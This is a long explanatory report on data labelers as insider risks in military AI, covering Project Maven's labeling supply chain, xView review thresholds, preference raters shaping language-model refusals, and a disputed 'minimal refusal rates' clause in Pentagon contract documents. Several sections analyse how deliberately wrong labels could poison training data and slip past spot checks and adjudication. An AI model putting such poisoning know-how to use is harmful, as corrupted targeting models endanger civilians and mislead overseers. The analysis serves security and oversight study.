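# Data Labelers and Annotation Contractors as Insiders in Military AI

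## What does a data labeler do, and when is one an insider?

A data labeler attaches judgments to data so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. A judgment, or label, can be as simple as a box marked "truck" around a truck in an aerial photograph. Labelers for chatbots write example answers or choose the better of two answers to the same question. Those who compare answers are usually called raters. Many labelers work for annotation contractors, companies that supply labelers or labeled data to governments and AI developers. Others find tasks on gig platforms.

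Armed forces depend on this work most visibly in image recognition. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) began Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone footage. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. When NGA (2024) invited bids for a labeling contract worth up to $708 million, it wrote that Maven's algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling". Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, described labeling as key to a model's ability to separate friend from foe. MeriTalk quoted him as saying that telling combatants from non-combatants is "one of the hardest things we do in targeting".

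Security offices call someone an insider if their authorized access lets them harm an organization. Labelers have no password to the model and may never see it, so whether they are insiders depends on what happens to their labels after they submit them.

### From a drone image to a box on a screen

Before anyone labels a drone image, someone has to decide which objects to look for. In 2017, Marine Col. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said the immediate list had 38 classes of objects, chosen especially for the fight against the Islamic State, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Labelers don't draw boxes around objects that aren't on the list, so the model won't learn to report them.

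The images then go to labelers with labeling instructions, the written rules for what each label covers. The Intercept found from internal emails that Google, then a Maven contractor, sent raw imagery and instructions to the crowd-work company CrowdFlower in October 2017, and that engineers improved the instructions over the following month.

The public record of the steps after that is patchy for Maven but much better for xView, a public set of satellite images that NGA built with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes the work in detail. Labelers took one square kilometer at a time and drew a tight box around every object, skipping those less than about 20 percent visible. They marked a truck's specific type, such as pickup or utility truck, if they could tell, and otherwise used the general label "truck". Each labeler handled a single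 general category, so one person might mark all the trucks in a square.

Quality reviewers then checked the labels. In xView, labelers took turns checking each other's boxes, and supervisors then looked for duplicates, invalid labels and unfinished squares. Finally, experts labeled six squares from each batch themselves and compared the results. These squares served as gold items, meaning items with a known correct answer. A batch passed if, on these squares, at least 75 percent of the labelers' boxes matched an expert's box and the labelers had found at least 95 percent of the objects the experts had marked.

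The accepted labels and their images make up the dataset used to train the model. The model predicts where the trucks are, and the training software compares the prediction with the labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the next prediction is closer. This repeats a very large number of times. The software treats every label as correct, so if a labeler marked a bus as a truck, it corrects the model toward calling the bus a truck. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025), a paper about catching deliberate corruption of training data (data poisoning), makes the general point that training data significantly shapes behavior even in systems designed to depend on it less.

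The finished model runs on live video. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, analysts using Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, see a possible target inside a yellow box on the screen. Analysts remain responsible for validating what the software has marked. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the agency also wants to turn more of its analysts' recorded observations into new labels. This would make the analysts who check one model's output labelers for the next model.

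A detection can have serious consequences within minutes. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven flagged a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm laborers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. The detection was correct, since there was a vehicle, but a box marked "vehicle" doesn't identify the people inside.

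### From a pair of answers to a refusal

Maven Smart System also contains commercial language models, which, according to CSIS, help analysts query documents and find patterns in thousands of detections. Developers first train these models on enormous amounts of text, then bring in labelers when turning the resulting text predictors into assistants.

Some labelers produce instruction data, which pairs example requests with answers for the model to imitate. Others produce preference data by recording which of two or more answers they judge better. Suppose an officer asks a model to read a set of intercepted messages and name the house to strike. One answer names a house, while the other summarizes the messages, declines to choose, and refers the officer to the people who approve targets. A rater reads both, consults the labeling instructions, and selects one.

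That click doesn't go straight into the assistant. The developer first uses a large collection of such choices to train a separate reward model, whose only job is to score answers the way the raters would have. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the assistant toward whatever scores well. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the same sequence in brief. (Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the preferences.)

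The assistant will tend to decline if raters mostly preferred the cautious answer, and to comply if they mostly preferred the answer that named a house, including on requests no rater saw. A stable tendency like this is called a disposition, a term that covers what a model refuses, whom it defers to and what it reports as a threat.

One preference label normally has little effect among thousands of others, but *SAFER* (2025), a paper on the inner workings of reward models, cites several studies in which small changes to preference labels noticeably biased the result. Preference labels are also harder to check than boxes drawn on images. A reviewer can look at a photograph and see whether the truck is there, but two careful people may honestly disagree about which answer was better.

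### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples include contractors, vendors and people who develop the organization's products. The threat includes harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly".

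Other definitions are narrower, and they would leave many labelers out:

- NIST's *insider* entry, in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a version that keeps the word for those who use their access in ways nobody approved.
- Britain's National Protective Security Authority long required that a person exploit their access or intend to, a definition that NPSA has since replaced.
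- US rules for companies that handle classified work, which the eCFR publishes online, limit the word to "cleared contractor personnel". A crowd worker without a security clearance falls outside it.

CISA's definition is the most useful of these for labeling, because a wrong label has the same effect on training whether the labeler made it by accident or on purpose.

A labeler has permission to submit labels, which the developer uses to change the model. A labeler can therefore alter the model through authorized work, much as a bookkeeper can alter a company's accounts without a key to the safe. Discussions of insiders at AI companies usually focus on people with more direct access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), for instance, is concerned with employees and contractors whose privileged access would let them steal, misuse or tamper with a model, none of which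 a labeler can do directly.

Insiders of this sort can do harm in four ways.

- A malicious labeler gives wrong labels on purpose, perhaps over a grievance or for money. CISA also counts collusion here, where one or more insiders work with an outsider.
- A careless labeler skims the instructions or slips. CISA separates negligence from honest accident, though the dataset ends up with the same error.
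- A compromised labeler has lost control of the account, so that someone else is submitting the labels. Remote work makes this harder to notice, and CISA's 2026 revision of its insider guide has more on how such work changes an organization's control over access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA updates insider threat guide*.
- An unwitting labeler works honestly and carefully and still contributes to a harm they know nothing about, for example because the instructions are wrong.

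An account executive at Figure Eight, formerly CrowdFlower, told The Intercept that the workers who did early labeling for Maven on its platform did not know they were working for Google or the military. A worker who received a bad instruction therefore had little chance of seeing why it mattered, though this isn't evidence that the workers harmed anything.

The four are difficult to tell apart afterward. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the software company SailPoint, says of insiders in general that malice, a mistake and a hijacked account look alike when the credentials are legitimate. A label gives an investigator even less to go on, because a bus marked "truck" doesn't show why the labeler got it wrong.

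### What "unreviewed" means

An unreviewed insider is one whose individual decisions nobody else is required to check before they take effect. A label takes effect when it enters the model's training data. Checking the average quality of a batch does not count as checking the individual labels in it. Four cases show which insiders this definition covers.

A labeler is reviewed if a second person must check every item, but this review may provide less assurance than it seems to. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) tracked 74,128 labels of storm and fire damage to buildings in drone, aircraft and satellite images. The 187 labelers, nearly all of them school students, spent a median of about two seconds or less on each building outline. One reviewer checked every image tile, and a committee then checked the results. The committee changed 6.85 percent of the drone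 labels that had passed review, 14.05 percent of the aircraft labels and 20.86 percent of the satellite labels. In the aircraft and satellite images, most of these changes were to buildings that the reviewer had left alone. The committee's view is not ground truth, so these figures measure disagreement rather than error. They do suggest that a reviewer's approval often means only that the reviewer did not intervene.

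Spot checks leave a labeler's work unreviewed outside the sample. Manzini and colleagues cite xBD, another set of damage images, whose makers gave all labels a basic check for obvious errors and had experts examine a random 4 percent. If someone had slipped ten plausible wrong labels into a dataset like that, the experts' sample would have had about a two in three chance of missing all ten. Spot checks are good at finding a labeler who is often wrong, but they are less likely to catch one who deliberately mislabels a few chosen items.

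The quality lead who overrules others is probably the clearest case of an unreviewed insider. The lead settles disagreements between labelers, which is called adjudication, and that decision is normally final. Unless someone else must confirm the lead's rulings, the lead can replace a correct label with a wrong one without anyone having to check it. The lead also handles far more items than any labeler does. In the damage study, 93 people labeled the satellite images and three or four reviewed them, an average of roughly 360 buildings per labeler and more than 8,000 per reviewer. Without the committee above them, those three or four reviewers would have made the final decision on every label.

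A vendor's project manager may never label an image, but decides who works on which items, which answers count as correct on the gold items, and how to reply when labelers ask what a rule means. In xView, such questions went to the dataset team, including one about what separates a facility from a building. Whoever answers a question like that decides the label for every such object. The manager is reviewed if the customer must approve the manager's decisions before they reach the labelers, but unreviewed if the customer sees only the finished data, even if a second person has checked every bounding box.

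One standard security remedy for people in such positions is dual control, a rule that no one person can complete a sensitive act alone. Its military form is two-person integrity. NIST's *dual authorization* entry adds a demanding condition, that each of the two people must be able to detect incorrect procedures in the task.

Separation of duties divides a process so that nobody has enough privileges to misuse it alone. In the example from NIST's *SoD* entry, the person who authorizes a paycheck should not also prepare it.

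### The case against the word

One reasonable objection to calling labelers insiders is that they are numerous, easy to replace, and see only fragments of the work. The Intercept described crowd platforms that cut jobs into minuscule portions and paid as little as a dollar an hour. In the damage study, software split the buildings into 153,178 pieces, and the average labeler handled about half of one percent of them. A person who sees a few hundred anonymous rooftops and doesn't know who the customer is can hardly plan to sabotage a targeting system. Calling that person an insider puts them in the same category as an engineer with full access to the model, and could easily become an excuse for treating badly paid workers as suspects.

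Most of this seems right for an individual worker drawing boxes, at least where the work is spread across many people. It holds less well when one labeler handles a whole category, or when a category is so rare that a few dozen labels make up most of the model's training data for it. It doesn't apply to quality leads or project managers, who are few and see the whole job. Labelers' ignorance of the customer protects only against malicious insiders. A careless or unwitting labeler can do harm without a plan, and having thousands of people follow the same mistaken instruction makes the error more consistent.

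## Who labels the imagery for Project Maven?

Over nine years, the labeling for Project Maven has moved from anonymous workers on a gig platform to one company with about 150 employees in Virginia. The public record covers the start and end of that period fairly well, but the middle poorly.

The Department of Defense memo that created Maven, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (April 26, 2017), assigns the new team to field software that helps analysts with drone video. The first step it lists is to "organize a data-labeling effort". Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who wrote the memo, did not specify who would do the labeling.

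### The first training sets

The Project Maven team began with six people, none of them experts in AI or computer science, according to Allen's (2017) *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article on the project's first months. By December 2017, people had individually labeled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. If 150,000 was the running total when the article appeared on December 21, reaching a million would have required labeling about 20,000 images a day for six weeks. The team wanted so many because a model had to work across different altitudes, camera angles, image resolutions and densities of objects.

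Six people could not label the first 150,000 images themselves, and the Pentagon's analysts had little time to spare. Allen wrote that a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of the data from a single drone. Allen did not say who labeled the images.

The first models reached analysts in early December 2017, and accounts of how well they worked differ a lot. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, cites a Defense One report that the software was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week into combat trials. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who conducted hundreds of interviews for her 2026 book on Maven, describes much worse performance. According to a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), special operators in Somalia found the first software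 useless and disconnected it. A Maven contractor later helped them get some use out of it, but its detections were still wrong more than half the time.

Both figures could be right, because "accuracy" can mean different things. Suppose some footage contains 100 vehicles, and a model draws boxes around 80 of them and another 120 around rocks, sheds and shadows. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 60 percent of its boxes are wrong. Neither Trajectory Magazine nor Kraus explains how the figures were calculated, so this is only one possible explanation.

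False detections can result from bad labels, too few images, or terrain missing from the training data, so it would be a mistake to blame the labelers for the poor early results.

### The crowd at CrowdFlower

The best-documented Maven labelers of 2017 are the crowd workers who received tasks through Google and CrowdFlower (later Figure Eight). Emails that The Intercept obtained show that Google wanted labels for wide-area motion imagery, which covers a large area in a continuous series of pictures. The labels were meant to help Google's software tell buildings, trees and other objects apart. According to leaked documents, the eventual goal was to let officials "click on a building and see everything associated with it", including people and vehicles.

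Will Pleskow, the account executive who confirmed Figure Eight's role, told The Intercept at a trade show in September 2018 that customers could choose whether to reveal who they were, and that "most of the time, it's kept anonymous". A former worker said tasks usually came with a reason, such as helping machines recognize a product, but without the name of the company that would receive the data. Another recalled learning the customer's identity in only a handful of cases, typically academic studies. Workers therefore had no reason to find the secrecy around Maven unusual.

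Figure Eight's platform as a whole had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, as well as in the United States. The Intercept did not report which countries the Maven tasks went to, so it's possible that no one in Russia saw any of the Pentagon's tasks.

It is also unclear how many of the crowd's labels ended up in models that the military used. The first models probably didn't use them, since those worked on ordinary video from small ScanEagle drones, a different kind of imagery from what Google sent out. Google's own models are more likely to have used them. According to Kraus, those models supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until Google's contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. If Google had trained those models on the crowd's labels, judgments by people who had never heard of Maven were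 still affecting what analysts saw in a war zone more than two years later, after Google had left.

It is also unknown how long the crowd kept working on Maven. When The Intercept asked, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not reply.

Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, told The Intercept that workers should have a right to know what they are working on, especially when it is morally or politically controversial. Telling workers who the customer is seems fair and lets them refuse the job, but it also creates a security risk because a hostile worker learns which tasks are worth corrupting.

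### Contractors under contractors

Google was a subcontractor of ECS Federal, a Virginia technology company that served the Pentagon as a prime contractor, meaning it held the government contract and brought in other firms. SAM Daily (2017), which republishes federal contract notices, lists a $36.9 million award to ECS on September 29, 2017, for machine learning and computer vision engineering. The notice does not mention Maven, but its date and subject fit ECS's description of itself as a lead prime contractor on the program since 2017.

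The other firms are harder to trace. *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)* (Poulson, 2021) uses federal spending records to map three Maven contracts held by ECS, code-named Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche. The subcontractors included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Palantir, Rebellion Defense and Clarifai, an image-recognition company.

Google was missing from the public list, even though the Pentagon had confirmed its role. Poulson found Carahsoft, a reseller whose many suppliers include Google, listed for analysis of training data and an object-detection algorithm. That listing may reflect Google's work, but Poulson doesn't establish that it does.

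The chain from the Pentagon to the workers drawing boxes on the imagery ran through at least three companies: ECS, Google and CrowdFlower. Federal subcontract reporting covers only the firms that a prime contractor hires directly, so a search of the records would not have turned up CrowdFlower. Without the leaked emails, the public would probably never have learned that crowd workers were involved.

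Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the Pentagon later removed roughly $200 million in contracts from the public databases, including the $142 million Pavement contract. An official cited two exemptions in the procurement rules, one of them for national security, but the Pentagon would not say whether that one applied. Kraus adds that Maven's budget is classified and that the program has for years been exempt from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests.

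The government can see more than the public can. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2022) evaluated whether officials were monitoring Maven's contracts properly. But the public record of the middle years consists mostly of company names. ECS says it has delivered more than 1,500 models and validated more than 2,000, but its account doesn't identify the people who labeled the data.

### Scale AI and the move to NGA

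Scale AI, a San Francisco company that specialized in labeling, worked on Maven before losing the next contract to Enabled Intelligence, a much smaller firm. After the loss, Scale AI said it was proud of its team's four years on the program, in a statement quoted in Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*. If that work continued until the new award in 2025, it began in about 2021.

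Maven seems to have been very important to Scale. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, Manson suggests that the company could credit its rise to Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project. Neither the excerpt nor Scale's statement specifies how many people labeled for Maven or where they worked.

Demand for labels was growing at the same time. According to Kraus, Maven started with drone video and began training models on satellite photos in 2020. NGA then took over much of the program. Poulson dates the transfer to January 2023, while Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* puts it in 2022. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit from under a hundred a day to a thousand, and that language models had then raised it to five thousand.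 These are the agency's own figures, but even a much smaller increase would mean that each labeling mistake could affect more targets.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find possible targets and passed them to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest". According to Kraus, it shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Ukrainian gunners were thus relying partly on models built by a US program, and indirectly on whoever had labeled the images for it. This doesn't show who labels images for Ukraine's own models.

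Kraus's review has no information on who labels images for the Chinese military. Manson devotes a chapter to the supposed AI arms race between China and the United States, but when she asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI warfare, Kraus writes, the official answered only that it is very difficult to know an enemy's mind. If the Chinese military trains its detection models as Project Maven does, it also needs labelers and must decide how far to trust them.

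### One contract for everything

In September 2024, NGA invited bids for Sequoia, its largest labeling contract so far. The agency chose to award it to a single company, and government offices order labels from that company as they need them, for up to seven years. Orders can total at most $708 million and may come to much less.

Sequoia covers more than Maven. NGA wanted labels for several of its own programs, for the Department of Defense and for the wider group of agencies that work with geographic intelligence. The contract also covers language processing and models that automate office work. NGA posted the full request for proposals on a classified website, so the public can't check what NGA required for accuracy, review or staff clearances.

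NGA awarded the contract to Enabled Intelligence in September 2025. The award became public only in late November, after a government shutdown, when Bloomberg's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) reported that the firm had beaten Scale. The contract runs for three years, with an option for four more, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*. The partners include the US subsidiary of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, the satellite-imagery company Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence) and Whiteboard Federal. Intelligence Community News' *Enabled Intelligence secures NGA SEQUOIA contract*, which carries the company's announcement, also mentions "others" but does not name them or describe how the partners will divide the work.

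Scale stayed in defense work. In May 2026, the Pentagon gave it a separate $500 million contract to help sift through data and make decisions, as reported in Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

### The people at Enabled Intelligence

Peter Kant founded Enabled Intelligence in 2020, after seeing AI projects at the research institute SRI International stall for lack of accurately labeled data. The company does all its labeling in-house, Kant told Observer, and more than half of its work is for government programs. It is headquartered in Falls Church, Virginia, close to most of its customers.

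The available staff numbers don't fit together neatly:

- In 2022, the Governor of Virginia announced an expansion that was supposed to create 117 jobs.
- In November 2025, Observer reported more than 130 employees. The company had doubled its workforce in the last week of October and doubled it again by early November.
- In April 2026, the Fairfax County Economic Development Authority's *How Enabled Intelligence and Melwood Are Redefining Talent Strategy* (2026) gave a figure of 110, with growth to more than 200 expected within two years.
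- In October 2026, the company had 150 employees in Virginia and 30,000 square feet of offices, according to Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026).

The drop from 130 to 110 may come from different ways of counting, for instance whether interns or staff outside Virginia are included. If Observer's 130 is the number after the two doublings, Enabled Intelligence had about 30 to 35 employees when it won the contract, and not all of them would have been labelers. In that case, most of the people who now label for Sequoia would have joined after the award.

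Kant got the idea for the workforce from reading about an Israeli military unit that trains autistic service members to label data. Kant told Observer that about 60 percent of the staff are neurodivergent, a term that covers autism and other differences in how people think and learn. Kant argues that many neurodivergent people are unusually good at concentrating on detail and spotting patterns, and that other employers overlook them.

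Many recruits come through Melwood, a nonprofit that trains people with disabilities (Melwood, 2025). Several of the company's first employees had taken Melwood's 14-week IT course. The two organizations now run a one-week bootcamp in which participants practice marking train tracks, vehicles and aircraft on satellite images. More than 130 people had completed it by November 2025, and dozens had gone on to paid internships and longer-term jobs. The bootcamp replaces a conventional interview and lets the company see how people label before hiring them. An occupational therapist then helps newcomers settle into the workplace.

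Under Sequoia, these employees label aircraft and other military equipment, as well as storm damage, changing coastlines and the effects of wildfires. The same workforce therefore makes quite different kinds of judgments, from recognizing a type of aircraft to deciding whether a roof is damaged.

Kant told the Fairfax authority that nothing leaves the company unless it is at least 95 percent accurate, compared with 60 to 70 percent for the industry. A quality control analyst there described the same standard as a maximum error rate of 5 percent. Newsroom America, working from a release by the Fairfax authority, gives the accuracy as "approximately 95%" rather than as a minimum.

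All these figures come from the company or from organizations that promote it, without an explanation of how the company measures accuracy. xView, for instance, set one threshold for finding objects and a lower one for matching an expert's boxes, so a single percentage doesn't show what was measured. Even if Kant's figure is correct for individual labels, a million labels that just met the standard would include 50,000 wrong ones.

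The company has said less about security clearances. Washington Technology describes its business as labeling sensitive and classified data for government agencies, and the 2022 expansion included classified and unclassified offices. This suggests at least some labelers have clearances, but none of these accounts gives a number. Kant recalled phoning people who had been waiting for jobs and asking, "Can you start on Tuesday?" Since a full clearance usually takes months, those recruits presumably either had one already or started on work that didn't require it.

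People may also do a smaller share of the labeling in the future. In August 2026, Enabled Intelligence announced a partnership with the AI company Seekr to expand its labeling for NGA (Edwards, 2026, *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*).

### What changed after 2017

The biggest change is that the labelers' employer now knows who they are. Enabled Intelligence has met its employees, trained them and watched them work, and it can ask a particular person why they labeled a bus as a truck. In 2017, ECS and Google were intermediaries between the Pentagon and CrowdFlower, a platform whose workers were anonymous. Today's labelers also know roughly what their work is for, because their employer advertises it. They can therefore raise a concern about an instruction that makes no sense for a military purpose, which a CrowdFlower worker could hardly have done.

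This should help most against stolen accounts and careless work. It helps less against a trusted employee who decides to do harm, because that person now knows the customer and can learn which objects matter. A small staff also gives each person more influence. If 100 people share the work evenly, each contributes 1% of the labels, compared with 0.01% in a crowd of 10,000. Specialists in rare aircraft would contribute an even larger share of the labels for those aircraft.

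Employees of a private contractor still decide what each object is, though NGA can reject finished data and may well help write the labeling instructions. Under Sequoia, one company now holds the contract for labels across many programs. If its staff consistently misread a rule about, say, what counts as a military truck, the same mistake could reach several models at once. With two independent suppliers, NGA could have had both label some of the same images and looked for disagreements. With a single-award contract, it would have to arrange that check separately, by having its own analysts or one of the partners repeat part of the work.

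## Who writes and ranks the text that trains military language models?

The US military mostly uses language models that companies built for the public. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office calls this a "commercial-first approach" (CDAO, 2025). If an officer asks such a model to choose a house to strike and it declines, the refusal probably stems from the work of raters the developer hired to improve a chatbot for civilians.

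A military language model may be trained on up to three sets of labeled text. The first is the developer's general training data, which every version uses. The second is the data used for any further training of a government version, and the third is data the armed forces pay contractors to produce. The sets differ in who employs the labelers and in whether any official could look at their work.

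### The civilian product underneath

More than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for using AI tools in unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the other two tools were added in August 2026. For classified networks, the Pentagon signed agreements on May 1, 2026 with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026).

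The developer chooses who writes and ranks the general training data for these models. Developers commonly buy much of it from annotation contractors, which use their own staff or freelancers. xAI, the developer of Grok, also employs raters directly and calls them tutors. The Pentagon gets access to the finished model, and CDAO's announcement of its agreements with the developers doesn't mention any right for officials to inspect the ratings.

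Most of these raters judged answers for ordinary users. A rater may have compared thousands of replies about recipes, software bugs and medical worries without ever seeing a request about intercepted messages, but those comparisons affect how the model answers such a request.

When the military changes supplier, it changes the raters too, as it did in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge overturned the designation in August, but a second case is still before another court. On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the Maven Smart System work had moved months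 earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes Michael as saying that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both.

Those comparisons are about convenience. Users may not notice that a new model refuses different things, or defers to different people, until someone makes an unusual request.

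### The 2025 agreements

In July 2025, CDAO announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The actual sums may be much smaller. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists a potential value of $1,999,999 for OpenAI's agreement, although it also reproduces the Pentagon's notice of a $200 million award. The reason for the difference is unclear.

In its own announcement, OpenAI emphasized cyber defense and administrative work, such as improving health care for service members. It said every use had to fit its policies.

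The contracts describe much closer cooperation than that. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". The shared contract language anticipated "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The Pentagon could brief the developers on missions and threats and give them "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases". Company engineers and policy experts were to join officials in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as a game.

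Benchmark datasets are the items on that list closest to labeled data. A benchmark is a set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers, so someone has to decide what counts as a good answer to a military question. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it scores well, those decisions will shape the model even if the benchmark never enters the training data. Officials could therefore influence a model's dispositions without seeing any ratings.

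The Intercept doesn't mention raters or data vendors in its account of the documents. This leaves open whether "refinement" meant new training or only better software around the model. In an amendment dated February 27, 2026, OpenAI also agreed to place engineers with military organizations, including combatant commands, to help staff set up and use its system. Those engineers would see where the model fails, which is useful for deciding what data to commission next. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight".

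### What makes a model military

Vincent's September article calls the new models "military-tuned" but doesn't explain who tuned them or how. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) gives more detail on ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, and mostly describes a separate computing environment with extra security functions. A former defense official told Nextgov that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. Both agencies can do this work without looking at any training data.

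ChatGPT Mil may well behave the same way as the civilian product. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in February that OpenAI was offering the military the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with the standard guardrails. If that was still true when ChatGPT Mil opened in August, the raters for the civilian product had in effect also decided what the military one would refuse.

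Other developers seem to have changed more. According to Albergotti, Google and xAI removed some restrictions from the models themselves. Reason cites a report in The Verge that Claude's government versions "have looser guardrails", and adds that the modified constitutions, the documents that set out how these versions should behave, are not public.

A developer can loosen a model's restrictions without any new labels by switching off a filter, which is a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers, or by rewriting the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It can also train the model further on new instruction data or preference data, which someone has to produce. The reports on Google, xAI and Anthropic don't specify which of these the companies did.

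If a developer did commission data for a government version, the labelers would again have worked for the developer or a vendor. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises that cleared safety and alignment researchers will stay involved in its classified deployment and help improve the systems. It doesn't mention officials reviewing training data.

**The public record doesn't show who rated the answers used to train these military models.** The accounts above don't include the name of a rater or vendor, or the country where the rating took place. The Pentagon may still know, since a redacted contract or classified file could contain a vendor's name.

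Military users could in principle become raters, since a complaint about a bad answer is a kind of preference label. But Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reported that OpenAI has said data from its GenAI.mil service will stay inside the government environment and won't train its public or commercial models. This leaves open whether the same data could train a model that only the military uses.

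### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One document released in the lawsuit describes a distinct military model. It lists the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes the dispute that followed.

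The clause appears in a version of the contract numbered P00003. A separate document signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, indicates that they agreed that day to an expanded P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed to its reporters that this was the final text.

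Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Days after that, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'", and that the document appeared to be an early draft from the department, which OpenAI rejected. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company.

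By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for such a model, but it is unclear whether the company agreed. The lawyer's first answer and the February 6 signatures suggest that it did, though the signatures don't show which text of P00003 the parties signed. The two denials and the lawyer's correction suggest that it didn't, as does OpenAI's public statement on February 28, months before the documents came out, that it was not providing "guardrails off" models. The executed contract would settle the matter, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave it to The Intercept. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading about "Mission Models", but the section's text is entirely redacted. Bliss's statement would also be true if the contract asked for the same thing in other words.

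Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". That may be too strong. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritize airstrike targets, and a military planner with a lawful task has good reason to want a model that will. A model could answer nearly all such requests and still refuse to help with, say, a massacre. But the readable part of the document doesn't describe what the model should still refuse.

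### Why fewer refusals would mean work for raters

If a developer did accept such a clause, switching off its filters would only partly help, because the model would still be trained to decline requests. The developer would normally need new training data to change that behavior.

Data writers would draft requests an officer might make, such as ranking a list of air-defense sites, and answer them in full. Raters would get new labeling instructions that favor answers that do the task, so for the intercepted messages they would now pick the answer that names a house. Training on these choices would make the model less likely to decline such requests.

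A model trained for minimal refusals would still refuse some requests, so someone would also have to write down which ones. This is difficult because the lawfulness of a strike often depends on facts that aren't in the request. Two officers could send identical questions about a convoy, one knowing that it carries weapons and the other that it carries refugees. A civilian rater who sees only the text can't tell these requests apart and would have to follow whatever rule the instructions gave.

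Measuring the refusal rate would also require raters, or software standing in for them. If a model receives 1,000 test requests, flatly declines 20 and gives partial answers with a warning to another 80, its refusal rate is 2 percent counting only flat refusals and 10 percent counting the partial answers too. Whoever decides which responses count as refusals therefore helps determine whether the developer has met the contract.

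### Data the Pentagon pays for

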